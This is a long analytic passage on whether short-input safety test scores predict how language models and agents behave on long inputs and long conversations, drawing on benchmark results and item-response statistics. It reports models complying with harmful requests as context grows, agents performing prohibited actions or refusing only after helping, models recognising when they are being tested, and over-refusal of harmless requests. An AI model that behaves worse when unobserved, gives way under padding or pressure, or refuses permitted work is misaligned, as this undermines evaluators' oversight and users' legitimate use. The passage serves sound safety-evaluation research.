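The most direct evidence comes from *LongSafety* (Lu et al., July 2025), which tested 16 models from 2024 on 1,543 items. Each item combines a harmful instruction with web documents on a related subject. The documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. Crowd workers found them by searching for keywords such as "fraud" and wrote three instructions for each, and the researchers kept the instruction most likely to produce an unsafe response. They also tested every model on the instructions alone, which in the published examples are one or two sentences long and total at most about 25 words.

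The table gives the percentage of safe responses. The last column squares the short score, for a reason that has to do with scoring.

| Model | Instruction alone | With documents | Short score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed models** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.3 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
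| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3 | 48.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 62.0 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| **Open models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 72.6 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 55.6 | 13.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |
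| Mistral 7B | 39.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 |

Every model scored 12 to 61 points lower with the documents, but the two scores were calculated differently. With documents, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after them, and the item counted as safe only if both responses were safe. The score without documents is based on a single response.

Requiring two safe responses lowers a score even if the documents have no effect. If the two responses to an item are independent and each is safe with probability s, both are safe with probability s². For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.899 squared is 0.81, close to the observed 0.777. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.742 squared is 0.55, far above the observed 0.134. The scoring rule could therefore account for most of Claude's drop but less than a third of Llama's.

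Independence is a strong assumption, because some instructions are more obviously harmful than others, so a model that refuses an instruction in one position will often refuse it in the other. If the documents had no effect, the long score would probably fall between the short score and its square. Across the 16 models, the average score fell by 34 points, from 70 on short inputs to 35 on long ones, and the average of the squared short scores is 51. Up to 19 of the 34 points could therefore come from the scoring rule.

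The instruction's position also matters in these data. Lu and colleagues describe cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B complied with an instruction placed before the documents but responded safely when it came after them. Separate scores for the two positions would let readers compare one long response with one short response.

The judge also changed, because the researchers removed one of its three copies of GPT-4o mini, the one that summarised the documents, when there were no documents. On 500 labelled responses to long inputs, the judge was 92.0% accurate with the summariser and 89.6% accurate without it. The researchers do not report a separate accuracy for responses to instructions alone.

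Some items are also incomplete without their documents. One item is an instruction to rewrite "the article" to claim that all wars are just. Without the article, a model can reasonably ask for it, and a judge would probably label that reply safe. Rewriting and summarising tasks make up 361 of the 1,543 items, though many of these are complete without a document.

### How well the short scores predicted the long ones

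Lu and colleagues conclude that a model with strong safety on short inputs is not necessarily safe on long ones. They do not report a rank correlation, but Spearman's correlation calculated from their short and long scores is about 0.73 for all 16 models, similar to the 0.70 calculated earlier for the classifiers in *LongGuard*. It is 0.90 for the eight closed models and 0.10 for the eight open ones. Squaring a set of scores doesn't change their order, so requiring two safe responses would not by itself explain the difference.

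These correlations are imprecise because there are so few models. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.33 to 0.90 for all 16 models, 0.5 to 0.98 for the closed models and −0.7 to 0.8 for the open ones. The difference between the two groups is only just significant at the 5% level, and that calculation treats related models, such as the two Claudes, as independent. Removing just Llama 3.1 8B raises the correlation for the open models from 0.10 to 0.29.

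Model size explains much of the disagreement between short and long scores among the open models. The three largest, with 46 to 72 billion parameters, have the three highest long scores, although some of the small models beat them on the short test. The short and long rankings of these three are identical, and the rank correlation among the five models with seven to nine billion parameters is 0.70. These subgroups are tiny, and the pattern was not predicted in advance, but it suggests that a developer could predict long scores better by using a model's size as well as its short score.

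A rank correlation of 0.73 also gives little indication of how far off a prediction may be. A straight line fitted to all 16 models predicts a long score of 40 for a new model with a short score of 74, but the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 72. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both scored about 74 on the instructions alone, but their long scores were 40.4 and 13.4.

For a short-input score of 74, lines fitted separately to the two groups predict a long-input score of 46 for a closed model and 20 for an open one, so prediction is not invariant between the groups in this sample. By Millsap's result, this does not prove that the test is biased, because the groups also differ in their average short scores. However, with 1,543 items, chance error would account for less than one point of the 26-point gap. Either the open models lost more safety on these items, or the documents made the items harder for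 open models in particular. Total scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Whether length or subject matter caused the drop

Two smaller experiments in *LongSafety* varied the added text. In one, Lu and colleagues tested four models on 400 items, giving each instruction alone, with random words, with documents on a different safety topic, and with its original documents. For each instruction, the three kinds of added text were the same length. All four models were least safe with the original documents, and each model's results with random words were similar to its results with documents on a different topic. The kind of added text made less difference to the two Llama 3.1 models than to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

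The other experiment used 200 items with documents of more than 8,000 words. The researchers cut the documents into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each one was, and built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words of text, then stayed roughly level. A 500-word test would therefore have been a good guide to the safety of the GPT-4o models at 8,000 words, but not of the Llama models.

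Length may still affect the GPT-4o models even though their scores stayed level. The shortest versions contained only the most relevant paragraphs, so longer versions had more text but a lower share of relevant text. If length makes a model less safe and a lower share of relevant text makes it safer, the two effects could cancel out.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split between models when harmful text from the user is made longer with little change in meaning. For Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate of harmful responses fell slightly, because the models sometimes expressed confusion about the repetition. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, it rose considerably as the text approached the maximum input length. These are old models, but both studies suggest that evaluators need to check the relation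 between short-input and long-input scores separately for each model family.

### LongSafetyBench

A separate paper with a confusingly similar name, *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* by Huang, Liu and colleagues, presents a training set called LongSafety and a test called LongSafetyBench. The test has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. One answer option is safe and relevant. The others typically represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, or noticing the risk but responding unsafely. Choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one, so the scores are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues.

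Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters have reported scores, from before any extra training, on LongSafetyBench and two short safety tests, SafetyBench and an attack-based version of SALAD-Bench. The rank correlation between these scores on LongSafetyBench, at a limit of 32,000 tokens, and on the short tests is −0.60 for SafetyBench and −0.43 for SALAD-Bench. The two short tests correlate at 0.66 with each other. With six models, a rank correlation needs to be nearly 0.9 to be significant, so none of these figures establishes a relation in either direction. LongSafetyBench also differs from SALAD-Bench in its questions and format, so even a reliable negative correlation could have causes other than length.

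Within the long test, scores at one length limit were better predictors of scores at another. The rank correlation between models' scores at the 32,000-token and 128,000-token limits was 0.77, and no score changed by more than about 6 points. But at the 32,000-token limit, the researchers cut text from the middle of longer questions. If they did the same at the higher limits, many questions would have been the same length at the 64,000-token and 128,000-token limits.

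The training experiments test whether safety learned on short inputs carries over to long ones. Huang and colleagues trained two models on their safety data and on a version with the same questions and answers but without the long documents. They mixed both versions with general long-input training data.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, long score | Qwen2.5 7B, long score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.2 | 51.4 |
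| Short safety data and general long data | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Long safety data and general long data | 54.5 | 63.7 |

In both models, short safety training produced more than 60% of the gain that long safety training did. This supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that short training cannot replace long training. Some of the gain from short training may have come from the general long data, which the researchers did not test alone. That data probably did not produce most of the gain, because mixing it with two other short safety sets changed the long scores by between −0.6 and 3.2 points.

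### How saturation hides a length effect

Saturated items, the ones nearly every model passes, can hide a general loss of safety as well as differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose a model's safety falls by one unit in the two-parameter model, and every item has a discrimination of 1. Its chance of a safe response would fall from 75% to 52% on a harder item, but only from 99% to 97% on a saturated one. Over 100 items, the larger drop would be obvious, but the smaller one would add about two failures, which could easily be chance.

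Saturated short-input scores also hide differences between models. If all models score the same on short inputs, the rank correlation between short-input and long-input scores is undefined, however much the long-input scores vary.

*LongSafety* includes a partial example. Lu and colleagues tested four models with two versions of an instruction to prioritise safety. With the stronger version, the models scored between 93.5 and 97.9 on short inputs and between 75.8 and 95.2 on long inputs.

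| Model | Short, no safety instructions | Long, no safety instructions | Short, strong instructions | Long, strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 97.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 37.1 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 96.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 93.5 | 75.8 |

The short scores still put the models in the right order, because 1,543 items reduce the chance error to about half a point. With 100 items, the error would be about two points, enough to change the order of the top three. How well short scores predict long scores also depends on the safety instructions a developer uses. In the table, the rank correlation between short and long scores for these four models is −0.6 without safety instructions and 1.0 with the strong instructions. Four models are too few to estimate either figure well, but a developer who validates a short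 test with one set of instructions should not assume that it will work with another.

Many older tests have little room left to separate current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* ran public refusal tests on six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of needless refusal, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% in the newer FalseReject. On tests of harmful requests, refusal rates ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%. The paper describes these rates as near the ceiling, although 59.7% leaves plenty of room for differences between models.

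Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that 15 models still refused 95% of openly stated harmful requests on average at 64,000 tokens, but refused far fewer requests whose harmful aim they had to infer. If a test contains only openly stated requests, models could therefore score near the maximum on both short and long inputs, and length would seem to hardly matter.

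### Conversations and newer models

Much of the other evidence from 2026 comes from conversations. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a classifier labelled every response. On the weapons request, all three models' first responses were safe 100% of the time. The rates fell to between 52% and 61% by the sixth response and to between 36% and 44% by the fifty-first. The first-response rates did not predict the decline or the later differences between the models.

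The user's demands accumulated as the input grew, so length was not the only thing that changed. Salmani and Lewis note that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time while the assistant's responses became less safe, so the latest message alone does not explain the decline. But the input still contained the earlier demands and concessions. Each model also talked to a user simulated by a copy of itself, so the three models were not under the same pressure.

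Fixed messages avoid that problem. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on 715 single requests and 100 scripted four-turn conversations. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.92. InternLM2.5 20B ranked first on single requests and GLM-4 32B ranked first on conversations. The two sets contain different items. The researchers also limited each reply to 512 tokens, so the input at the last turn included at most about 1,500 tokens of the model's own replies. The correlation is therefore useful evidence about short conversations, but not about inputs of 50,000 tokens.

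In medical tests, the safety of a model's first response can be a poor guide to its safety even two turns later. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. Across 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first responses were unsafe, compared with 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first responses than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% compared with 33.8%). But among conversations that began safely, 96.2% of Gemini's later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% of GPT's. These conversations are still short, so the change probably depends more on what the user says than on the number of tokens.

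Refusals can also rise with length when the request is harmless. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions based on false premises at several input lengths. Claude Haiku refused none of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000. This is another reason to pair harmful items with harmless ones.

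## Telling a change in refusal from a loss of ability

A model can avoid causing harm without refusing. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, may lose track of the task in a 50,000-token input or make a mistake that stops it from finishing. Agent benchmarks often report a harm score, which measures how fully the agent completed harmful tasks. This score falls whether the agent refused, misread the request or tried and failed.

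Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a company's staff and send them a phishing email. The run can end in several ways.

| Outcome | Example | Harm score | Evidence about the tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines before using any tool | 0 | The model declined |
| Delayed refusal | Looks up the staff, then declines to write the email | Partial | The model declined, but only after helping |
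| Completed harm | Sends the email | 1 | The model did not decline |
| Failed attempt | Writes the email but sends it to the wrong address | Partial | The model did not decline, and only a mistake prevented the harm |
| Misread request | Summarises the surrounding documents | 0 | None |
| Unusable output | Writes a garbled command that no tool can run | 0 | None |

In an invented example, an agent attempts a harmful task 100 times at each of two input lengths. At 500 tokens it refuses 60 times, completes the task 35 times and produces unusable output 5 times. At 50,000 tokens the counts are 30, 10 and 60. The agent looks safer at the longer length if the evaluator measures completed harm, which falls from 35% to 10%, but less safe if the evaluator measures refusals, which fall from 60% to 30%. If the evaluator drops the unusable runs, the refusal rate instead rises from 63% to 75%. *LPS-Bench*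 (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, excludes failed runs from its safe rate in this way.

Nobody knows what the agent would have done in the 60 unusable runs, so its refusal rate without those failures could be from 30% to 90% at 50,000 tokens, compared with 60% to 65% at 500. Reporting every count makes that uncertainty visible. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) classifies runs cut short by technical failures separately as "Indeterminate".

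### AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail*, published in December 2025, measured refusals and ability as the input grew. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, with simulated tools. The researchers used the easiest version of the 44 public tasks, which gives step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that planning ability would matter as little as possible. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed, and a judge to label refusals.

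The researchers then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, or less if the model's context window was smaller. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, text on a topic related to the task, or other AgentHarm tasks that the agent was told to ignore. It came before or after the real task. The four models date from April to September 2025. The table shows how their results changed as the researchers added random tokens after the task.

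| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell to about a third | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Rose at first, then returned to about its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
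| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Low throughout, with a slight fall | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

Grok has two figures because the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent, though both report a large fall in refusals. The abstract says that refusals fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section says they became "half as high", which would be about 40%.

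The type of padding mattered for GPT-4.1-nano, which scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Grok showed no such pattern. Both models' scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. Some of the tasks used as padding were themselves harmful, so an agent might refuse because of the padding rather than the task it was meant to do.

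### How much of the fall was lost ability

GPT-4.1-nano's results on harmless tasks allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in its harm score came from lost ability. If an agent carries out the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse as well as it carries out harmless ones, then

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × score on harmless tasks

The predicted harm score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 at 200,000 tokens. It falls to about a third, as the actual score did. If the refusal rate had stayed at 5%, the predicted score at 200,000 tokens would have been 0.38, so the loss of ability alone would have halved it.

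The estimate is rough because the score on harmless tasks also counts refusals as failures. If GPT-4.1-nano began to refuse harmless tasks too, some of its apparent loss of ability was really refusal.

The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, so these may not be a sign of caution either. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000, but its scores kept falling, and it did about equally well on harmful and harmless tasks.

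Differences in scoring and access make it harder to compare the models. The researchers used GPT-4.1-nano to identify refusals from every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 often responded to a harmful request by proposing a harmless alternative, and GPT-4.1-nano missed these refusals, so the researchers judged GPT-5's responses using GPT-4o with stricter instructions. They also accessed the models through different providers, whose own safety filters may have blocked some requests.

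### What the opposite shifts mean

In the length model, the terms for harder items, γ and τ, are the same for every AI model, so alone they would move every AI model's refusals in the same direction on a given item. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose while Grok's fell, so either the AI models shifted by different amounts (δ) or the items' discrimination changed.

If Grok's refusal rate fell to 10%, it ended below GPT-4.1-nano's, and that reversal can't be explained only by the tasks becoming worse at distinguishing models. If it fell to 40%, it matched GPT-4.1-nano's, which could mean that the tasks no longer distinguished the two. But GPT-5 still refused very often at up to 150,000 tokens, so the tasks could still distinguish between some models. Changes specific to each model are therefore the more likely explanation, whichever figure is right.

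A model-specific shift (δ) may reflect a provider's filter, the judge's errors or a loss of comprehension rather than a change in the tendency to refuse. Each of these can affect one model more than another, and δ would combine their effects. The study also does not rule out item-specific shifts (τ), because an item can become harder for every model while the models also shift by different amounts.

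Some shifts may be specific to a combination of model and item, and the equation has no term for these. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise at shorter lengths for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities than for tasks in other categories, and no category was the most affected in every model. However, each of the eight categories has only five or six of the 44 tasks, and four models are far too few to estimate terms for all these combinations.

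### Refusals that come too late

*When Refusals Fail* counts a refusal as delayed if the agent used at least one tool first. Only a small share of refusals were delayed, but the share grew with padding, especially for Grok. The researchers suggest that longer inputs may make models slower to recognise a harmful task. They also suggest that the agent may refuse only when it has to post or send something, because earlier steps, such as a search, look harmless on their own.

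A refusal rate can therefore stay the same while the agent does more harm. In the phishing example, an agent that refuses after looking up the staff has already given the user a list of targets. Evaluators can check whether refusals happen later at 50,000 tokens than at 500 by recording how many tool calls come before each refusal.

An agent can also refuse first and comply later. Asif and colleagues found that, as a simulated user kept pressing, this was rare for the strongest models but much more common for weaker ones.

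### Harmless tasks and comprehension checks

The harmless counterparts described earlier also show what an agent can still do at a given length. *BLINDSPOT* includes them, though it does not vary the number of tokens. In its adversarial runs, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a prohibited action 4% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 7% of the time. But Claude completed only 74% of the matching permitted tasks, while Llama completed 98%. Claude's lower rate of prohibited actions may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance or failure to act.

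A comprehension check tests whether the model has understood the request. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) asked each model, before it started a harmful task, whether the task could cause harm. The models put the probability above 99%, so if they went on to do the task, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the reason. In one condition, the study also supplied the correct tool at every step, which separates an agent's safety judgement from its ability to plan.

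To compare lengths, the evaluator has to repeat the comprehension check with the full 50,000 tokens. The check should be a separate run, because its question could itself prompt a refusal. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the model can find the request when asked about it, not that it found it during the task.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) instead has judges rate separately whether the agent's written reasoning recognises a risk, what type of action the agent takes next, and whether that action is safe. An agent that writes about the risk and then acts unsafely has a different problem from one that never mentions it, although the second agent may have noticed the risk without writing it down.

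If an agent at 50,000 tokens still completes the harmless task and describes the harmful request correctly, but refuses that request less often than at 500 tokens, its tendency to refuse has probably changed. If it fails the harmless task or misdescribes the request, the drop in refusals could come from lost ability. The harmless tasks also make a signal-detection analysis possible.

### Newer agents in longer interactions

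More recent agent studies vary the number of turns rather than the number of tokens. Asif and colleagues tested 13 models, including several from 2026, in runs that averaged 14.7 turns. The table shows how often four of these models carried out a prohibited action, as a percentage of each model's runs.

| Model | One turn | Four turns | Eight turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
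| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

A loss of ability can't explain the rise, because an agent must be able to carry out an action to be counted here. But the rise doesn't show that the agents became more willing to cause harm, since each extra turn gives them another chance to fail. With a constant 5% risk of failing on each turn, 34% of GPT-4o's runs would have failed by the eighth turn, twice the observed 17%.

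What the user says also matters. GPT-4o's rate for full runs fell from 22% to 11% when the simulated user could not see the agent's replies and adapt to them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found a smaller effect of extra turns. The unsafe rate on the same 180 scenarios increased from 43.3% to 49.4% when the limit rose from four turns to ten.

### Whether a model recognises the test

A safety score can also change with length if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and suspects one more often at one length than at the other. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 75% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations at 500 tokens and 50% at 50,000, its score drops from 93% to 85%. If it never suspects a test in real use, it would refuse 75% of harmful requests there at both lengths, so the test would violate invariance even though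 the model's behaviour in real use doesn't change with length.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The tests included AgentHarm. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Models may notice tests less often when they aren't asked.

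No published study appears to isolate the effect of length on whether a model recognizes a test. The closest evidence comes from *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, a May 2025 post about scenarios that test whether a model will disable its own oversight. The post describes lengthening the scenarios from 2,000–3,000 tokens to 8,000–12,000, while also making the conflicts less stark and the writing less formal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate of the probability that it was reading a test fell from 0.90–0.98 to 0.80–0.90. Length was only one of several changes, and the model still considered almost every scenario a test.

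Padding can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* cites an earlier retrieval test in which Claude 3 Opus suspected that someone had planted a statement about pizza toppings because it did not fit the surrounding text. A harmful task next to 200,000 random tokens would look at least as odd.

Making a test harder to recognise can again make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool that tests models in simulated scenarios, uses more realistic scenarios than its predecessor. On Claude models, the changes cut the rate at which models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. One change placed opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation, among mundane material. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic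 read the transcripts and found that these models had probably missed the opportunities.

It is also unclear how much recognising a test affects models' behaviour, or in which direction. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, 2025) reports that refusals rose by about 13% after prompts were rewritten to look more like real use. If models behaved better under test, one would expect refusals to fall. In another experiment, from Anthropic, realistic materials raised the share of comparisons in which test transcripts passed for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change the rate at which models cheated on tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that after two small models were fine-tuned on harmful advice, their answers shifted no less on the most test-like questions than on the others. None of these experiments compared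 input lengths.

To find out whether length affects how well models recognize tests, an evaluator could show them the 500-token and 50,000-token versions of each item alongside real transcripts and ask which are tests. The real transcripts would have to match each version in length, or a model could use length as a clue. In 2026 experiments, Menon had to cap test transcripts at 75,000 characters because the real ones were shorter. The evaluator would also need to balance the order of presentation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the test transcript as the more realistic of a pair 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second.

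## Whether safety tests measure one trait or several

A single safety score can combine several traits, such as a tendency to refuse openly harmful requests, an ability to notice a harmful request inside a document, and a general reluctance to answer. Most of the invariance tests described so far assume that a score reflects only one trait. An analyst needs to know how many traits a test measures before comparing its items at two lengths, because matching on too few traits can make items appear to have differential item functioning (DIF) when they don't.

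### How a mixture of traits creates false DIF

Suppose a test has 20 openly harmful requests and 20 that are embedded in a document. One model passes 14 of each kind at 500 tokens. Another passes 18 open requests and 10 embedded ones at 50,000 tokens. Both score 28, so an analyst who matches on total scores will compare them. The open requests will seem easier at 50,000 tokens and the embedded ones harder. Matching on both subscores avoids this, because the analyst then compares the second model only with models that also passed 18 open requests and 10 embedded ones.

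Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let θ be the trait the analyst matches on and η a second trait that affects an item. If both traits have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ at each length, results with the same θ still differ in η by

gap in η = fall in average η − ρ × fall in average θ

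With ρ = 0.5, if long inputs lower η by one unit and leave θ alone, the gap is 1. If they lower both traits by one unit, the gap shrinks to 0.5. A model with θ = 0 at 50,000 tokens is one unit above the average θ for that length, but its expected η is only half a unit above the average η. The gap disappears if θ falls by 1 and η by 0.5. A general loss of safety can therefore look like DIF on some items unless the traits fall in that proportion.

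Chen and Jin also simulated tests that measured two weakly correlated abilities. When the groups differed in ability and the tested item measured only one of the two, matching on total score flagged items without DIF far more than 5% of the time. Matching on both subscores kept false alarms near 5%, but with 250 people in each group, it detected a medium-sized DIF effect only about a fifth of the time. Few studies of language models have even 250 test-takers.

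### How analysts count traits

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of dimensions, called factors, that could explain why results on different items rise and fall together. It starts from the correlations between items or between whole benchmarks. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. Two items with a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so one factor accounts for 90% of the variation. If the two items are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1, and each factor accounts for half. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than random data would produce.

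Another approach is held-out prediction. The analyst hides some of the responses, fits item response models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and compares how well they predict the hidden responses. An extra trait can improve the fit to the visible data by fitting noise, but fitting noise will not improve predictions of the hidden data. Log-loss measures the prediction error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the item response model assigned to the actual response. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.69.

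### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In August 2026, Rivera and colleagues published the largest analysis of this kind. They collected one response per item from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. To count factors, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. They estimated each model's trait level on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates.

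One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, against a usual threshold of 0.95. One version of parallel analysis also indicated three factors, but another indicated two. Rivera and colleagues then fitted item response models directly to about 5,000 items and tested their predictions on language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second trait improved prediction greatly, a third added about half as much improvement, and a fourth helped only slightly. They conclude that there are at least two traits and use three to describe the results.

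The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models with high refusal strictness do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The average correlation between these three benchmarks is −0.18 with normal scoring and 0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard's scores are reversed. Truthfulness and refusal strictness are almost uncorrelated (0.01).

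If models refused less readily at 50,000 tokens, they would fail more of the harmful items and pass more of the harmless ones. A total score across both kinds of item could hide this change, because the extra passes would offset the extra failures. An analyst who matched on that total would then find differential item functioning (DIF) in opposite directions on the two kinds of item, although only the models' readiness to refuse had changed.

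The "contextual harm" factor comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, so its name does not refer to long inputs. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by simple text matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

### Several dimensions within HarmBench

In an October 2026 paper, Stewart and colleagues looked for a single trait within one benchmark. They used public results from HELM Safety, a leaderboard with four datasets that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Of its 398 usable items, 199 are direct harmful requests (standard), 99 put the request in a longer scenario (contextual), and 100 ask for protected text (copyright).

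The researchers set aside a fifth of the responses given by 81 language models and predicted them with several item response models. They repeated this with five different random splits.

| Item response model | Average log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One trait, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten traits, any item can reflect any trait | 0.282 to 0.287 |
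| Three traits, one for each item type | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one for each harm category | 0.255 |

The score of 0.470 probably makes the one-trait model look worse than it is. A simpler one-trait version, which gives every item the same discrimination, scored 0.330, so the two-parameter version seems to have fitted badly. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which means the average probability given to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rose from 72% to 77%. The three-trait version did better in all five splits, but three and seven traits predicted almost equally well, so the data do not determine the exact number of traits.

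Much of the improvement seems to come from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it, which has little to do with judging a request harmful. Without these items, two traits still predicted better than one in every split, but the second trait lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. This raised the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome by about one percentage point. A single refusal trait is therefore a much better approximation for the other 298 items than for HarmBench as a whole.

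### The DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic models

Stewart and colleagues also tested HarmBench items for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when models from different developers tend to score differently on an item despite having the same trait level. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel procedure with three bands of trait level. They found DIF in 13 items when they matched models on a single trait for the whole benchmark, but in only one when they matched models separately within the standard, contextual and copyright items. Logistic regression gave a similar result, with the number of items falling from 17 to two.

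Those counts use a strict cut-off, which allows a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the items tested. The paper's appendix also gives counts for a looser cut-off, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm on each item.

| Matching | Flagged items, strict cut-off | Flagged items, looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One trait for all 398 items | 13 | 94 |
| A separate trait for each item type | 1 | 50 |

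With the looser cut-off, we would expect about 20 false alarms among 398 items. Narrower matching reduced the number of flags from 94 to 50, which is still more than double the expected number of false alarms. Some of the remaining flags could arise because models from the same developer are similar, which the cut-offs do not take into account. Even so, the counts at the looser cut-off suggest that narrower matching removed many of the differences between developers but not all of them. When the researchers instead matched models within HarmBench's seven harm categories, two cybercrime items still had DIF at the strict cut-off.

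The drop from 13 items to one fits the idea that a mixture of traits had created false DIF. Stewart and colleagues warn that the drop does not prove this or rule out real differences between developers. They estimated each narrower trait from the same items they were testing for DIF. If one developer's models were better at contextual items for a reason unrelated to refusal, their estimated trait level would rise and the DIF would disappear. Matching on a separate total for each input length has the same drawback.

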